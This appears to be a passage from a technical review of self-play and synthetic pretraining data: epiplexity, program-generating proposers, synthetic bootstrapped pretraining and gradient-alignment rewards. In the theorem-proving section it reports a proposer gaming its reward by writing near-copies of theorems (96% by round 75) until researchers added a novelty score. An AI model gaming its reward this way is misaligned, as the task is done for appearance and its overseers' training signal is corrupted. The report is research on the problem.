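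They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells with values of 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and the values of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates.

| Rule | Behaviour | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so the pattern moves along | The model learned it quickly, and there was little to learn |
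| 30 | The result looks random | The model made no progress |
| 54 | The result is complex but partly predictable | The model kept improving with more computation |

The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much structure to learn. So computation can create training data that is useful, trivial, or just noise.

The mathematical results are more modest than the experimental ones. Finzi and colleagues proved that a cryptographic random-number generator can turn a short random input into a long output that looks entirely random to a limited learner but contains almost no structure. For structure, they proved only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least logarithmically with the data's length, assuming certain cryptographic functions exist. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help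 with any particular task.

### Programs as pretraining data

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn something useful from invented data alone. They started with two small networks, a proposer and a learner, both with random weights. The proposer wrote programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle run any program. The machine's language had eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations.

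Each program prints a series of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The learner predicts each byte from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next word. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes new programs. The system adds slightly altered versions of earlier successful programs, along with some unaltered old ones.
2. The machine runs all the programs.
3. The learner takes one training step on their output.
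4. The proposer trains on a reward that estimates how much each program's output contributes to the learner's progress.

In the Python experiments, invalid programs could ruin training. Here, every string of instructions runs and stops within a fixed limit, so the system doesn't need a gate to keep invalid programs out. It doesn't need a verifier either, because the correct prediction is the next byte the program prints.

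#### The reward

Difficulty would be a poor reward in this setting. A program that prints random bytes is as hard to predict as possible and always will be, but it has nothing to teach. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs whose output would push the learner's weights along the line in which they have recently been moving:

reward = | sum over all weights of g × s × d |

For each weight, g is how much training on the program's output would push it, and d is how far it has moved since the halfway point of the run so far. The factor s comes from the training algorithm and adjusts for the usual size of that weight's pushes. The vertical bars mean the absolute value of the total.

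Suppose a learner had only two weights, and the first had recently moved by 3 while the second had stayed still. Leaving out the factor s, three hypothetical programs would earn these rewards:

| Program's output | Push on the two weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a pattern the learner has been learning | 2 and 0 | 6 |
| Repeats a pattern it has mastered | 0.01 and 0 | 0.03 |
| Random bytes | 0 and 2 | 0 |

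Noise can cause large weight updates, but in a network with a million weights, those updates are unlikely to align with the direction in which the learner's weights have recently moved. Learnable patterns repeatedly produce updates in similar directions, so their effects accumulate.

The researchers chose this reward after trying several at small scale. The next table gives prediction error, in bits per byte, for learners with one million parameters. Lower is better, and a uniform guess over all 256 byte values would score 8. For the middle column, the system shuffled the rewards among the programs.

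| Test data | Random programs, no proposer | Shuffled rewards | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Audio | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |

The correct rewards helped on all four kinds of data. But shuffled rewards still produced about three-quarters of the improvement on text and melodies, and over a third on images, so much of the benefit came from other parts of the method. The altered programs may account for some of this benefit, because the system deliberately alters programs with a wide range of lengths and loop structures.

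#### How it can predict data it has never seen

Neither network trained on any natural data, so the learner's weights contain almost no information about English. The learner can still improve at predicting English without violating the data processing inequality, because it is given the earlier part of each passage when it predicts the next byte. Self-play can improve its ability to find patterns in its input, whatever that input is.

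Other tests support this explanation. Cowsik and colleagues showed the learner pairs of numbers followed by their sums, which wrapped around to 0 after 255. At first it output common bytes and copied earlier ones. After about four examples, it got the last four binary digits of the sums right, and by eight examples it got the first four right as well. It learned to reverse strings almost perfectly in the same way, without any change to its weights. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability.

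#### Did the proposer's data get better?

Most self-play experiments report only that the solver improved, which doesn't show whether later training examples were better than earlier ones. To test this, Cowsik and colleagues saved the proposer at many points in the run and built datasets from its programs, each using versions up to a different cutoff. They then trained a separate learner from scratch on the same amount of data from each dataset. Datasets with later cutoffs had higher epiplexity, and learners trained on them predicted text, audio and images better.

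By round 512, the proposer had also written programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these among 164 million random programs, about as many as the proposer would write in 160,000 rounds.

#### Scaling

Prediction error on natural data fell steadily as the researchers spent more computation, C, on self-play. They fitted the curve

error = E + A × C^(−α)

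where E is the level that the error approaches with unlimited computation, and a larger α means faster progress towards it. The table compares α with published values for models trained directly on similar data.

| Data | α, self-play | α, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.066 and 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
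| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

On web text, ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the error above E. The values are rough. The two for images differ by more than a factor of two, even though they come from the same pictures with their bytes arranged differently.

A similar α also does not mean similar performance, because the loss from self-play approaches a higher E. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, such as the spelling of English words or the capital of France. Self-play can keep supplying more universal structure but cannot supply contingent information. The one-million-parameter learner scored 5.34 bits per byte on web text, worse than the 4 to 5 that a model using only English character frequencies would score. Larger learners did better, but all had fewer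 than 25 million parameters.

The "zero data" in the title is also slightly overstated. The researchers never trained on web text or DNA, but they used prediction error on both to choose settings such as the learning rate.

A simple hand-designed alternative beat self-play on text and code. It generates strings from random grammars, with nested structure like that of language. Self-play did much better on images, music, audio and speech.

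The most practical use of self-play may be to prepare a model for ordinary training. A model with 24.4 million parameters needed 320 million tokens of environmental sound recordings to finish learning after self-play, compared with 496 million when it started from scratch. For images, it needed 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. The difference in final performance was much smaller, and these figures exclude the computation used for self-play.

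### Getting more from a fixed human corpus

Synthetic data can also help a model extract more from the human text it already has. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, point out that ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, although many documents are related. A research paper and the computer code that implements it are an example. Their method has three steps:

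1. Find pairs of similar documents in the corpus.
2. Train the model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Give it documents from the corpus, have it write a new related one for each, and pretrain a model on the real and synthetic documents together.

Given a forum post about San Diego coffee houses, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines in one attempt and a promotional article about the city's coffee scene in another. No verifier checked the results, and no stronger model helped write them.

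The researchers pretrained models with three billion parameters on the same number of tokens but different data. The baseline trained on a limited set of real text repeated 20 times. The second model trained on that set plus synthetic documents. The third had access to far more real text.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
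| Unique real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Accuracy, repeated text | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from synthetic documents | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from more real text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |

The synthetic documents therefore produced 42% as much gain as more real text did in the smaller experiment, and 48% as much in the larger one. The third model had 20 times as much unique text in the smaller experiment but only about ten times as much in the larger, because the researchers ran out of unique text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also tested models with six billion parameters, reports that the method closed up to 60% of the gap to a model with 20 times the unique data.

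This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the relationships between documents were already in the corpus. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to a weakness in how language models learn. A model that reads "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, and it may similarly miss connections between documents it reads separately. The synthetic documents state some of these connections in a form the model can learn from.

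In the smaller experiment, 15.1% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones. The share of synthetic documents with errors fell to 8.7% in the larger experiment, where the writing model had learned from more text. Training on unfiltered output can cause model collapse, but the researchers kept the real documents in the training data and ran only one round, so they did not test whether a second would bring a further gain. The comparison also counts only the tokens used in pretraining and excludes the compute used to write the synthetic documents. The method also depended a little on outside data, since the separate model that found the similar pairs was trained on it.

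### Rewarding a proposer for what the solver gains

The idea behind Cowsik and colleagues' reward also applies to models already trained on human text. Most proposers in the earlier sections earned rewards for difficulty, but a model can learn very different things from two tasks with the same solve rate. In one experiment with the Absolute Zero method, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) changed the proposer's reward to peak at a solve rate of 50%, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

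The most direct way to measure a task's value would be to train a copy of the solver on it and see whether the copy improves, but this takes a lot of computation. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses an estimate instead. It calculates the push that a correct solution to the new task would give to the solver's weights, and the push from solutions to a set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

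reward = cos(push from new task, push from reference problems)

The reward is 1 if training on the task and training on the reference problems would change the solver's parameters in the same direction, 0 if the two directions are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. A small training step on a task with a positive reward should therefore reduce the solver's error on the reference problems. Only tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails can earn this reward.

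#### Coding

The first experiment used the Absolute Zero method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions from the human-written MATH collection. The solver trained only on invented coding tasks, and the proposer never saw the reference problems.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% | – |
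| None (only the solver's answers earn rewards) | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| Match with reference problems | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

The new reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics result is less certain, because scores with the new reward typically varied by 2.9 points between the three runs. Also, the reference problems were mathematical, so the reward steered the coding tasks towards skills that the mathematics tests measure.

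Calculating the pushes takes time, and much of the advantage disappears when both methods get the same amount of computation. At 69 GPU-hours, the new reward was ahead by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, but at 40 GPU-hours it was behind on both.

#### Theorem proving

The second experiment used the 3,323 target theorems from Bailey and colleagues' self-guided self-play. The proposer received a target that the solver had already proved and wrote a new theorem based on it. The reference was the solver's own proof of that target, so this version needed no human proofs. However, the targets still came mostly from human problems.

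The proposer soon learned to exploit the reward by copying the original theorem. A copy gives almost exactly the same push as the original, so it earns a high reward but teaches the solver nothing new. By round 75, 96% of the invented theorems that qualified for the reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty score, which falls to zero when the new theorem uses exactly the same symbols and words as the original. Copying fell below 0.5%. The solver then proved as many targets in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours.

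The new method's advantage is mainly speed. After 150 rounds, it had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, though each was run only once. Both parts of the reward seem to matter, since rewarding novelty alone did slightly worse than rewarding difficulty.

### Does each round contain something new to learn?

The rewards above score individual tasks. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the whole loop in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that self-play stalls unless the learnable information in its data, which they measure by epiplexity, increases from round to round.

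They tested the measure on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. Tasks that required writing a program from examples contained much more learnable information than tasks that required finding a program's input or output. Stronger proposers also produced tasks with more of this information. Over repeated rounds of self-play, however, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the proposer's problems became less varied.

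This fits their argument, but a small experiment can't show that the amount must rise. In principle, a solver could keep improving if every round supplied the same amount of new and useful structure. Epiplexity also measures how much structure the data contains, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may not help with the task.

Wang and colleagues use "learnable information gain" differently, for the early warning described in the section on majority votes. It measures how much harder a new round's text is to predict than the previous round's. In the R-Zero run, four warning signs that are more common, including the variety of the model's output, gave no clear signal. But random text would also be hard to predict, so it would score a high gain, the same problem that led Cowsik and colleagues to reject difficulty as a reward. The measure is therefore better at detecting that a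 loop has run out of new material than at showing that new material is useful.

Neither measure needs human reference problems, so neither can show whether a model is getting better at what people want from it. To keep a loop going, Liu and colleagues recommend updating the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, giving the model more parameters or more time to reason, and having it look for outside information. They want the proposer to search for documents about whatever the solver is getting wrong, whereas SPICE drew its questions from a fixed set. They haven't tested this design and expect the search to be difficult because the model would have to recognise what it doesn't know.
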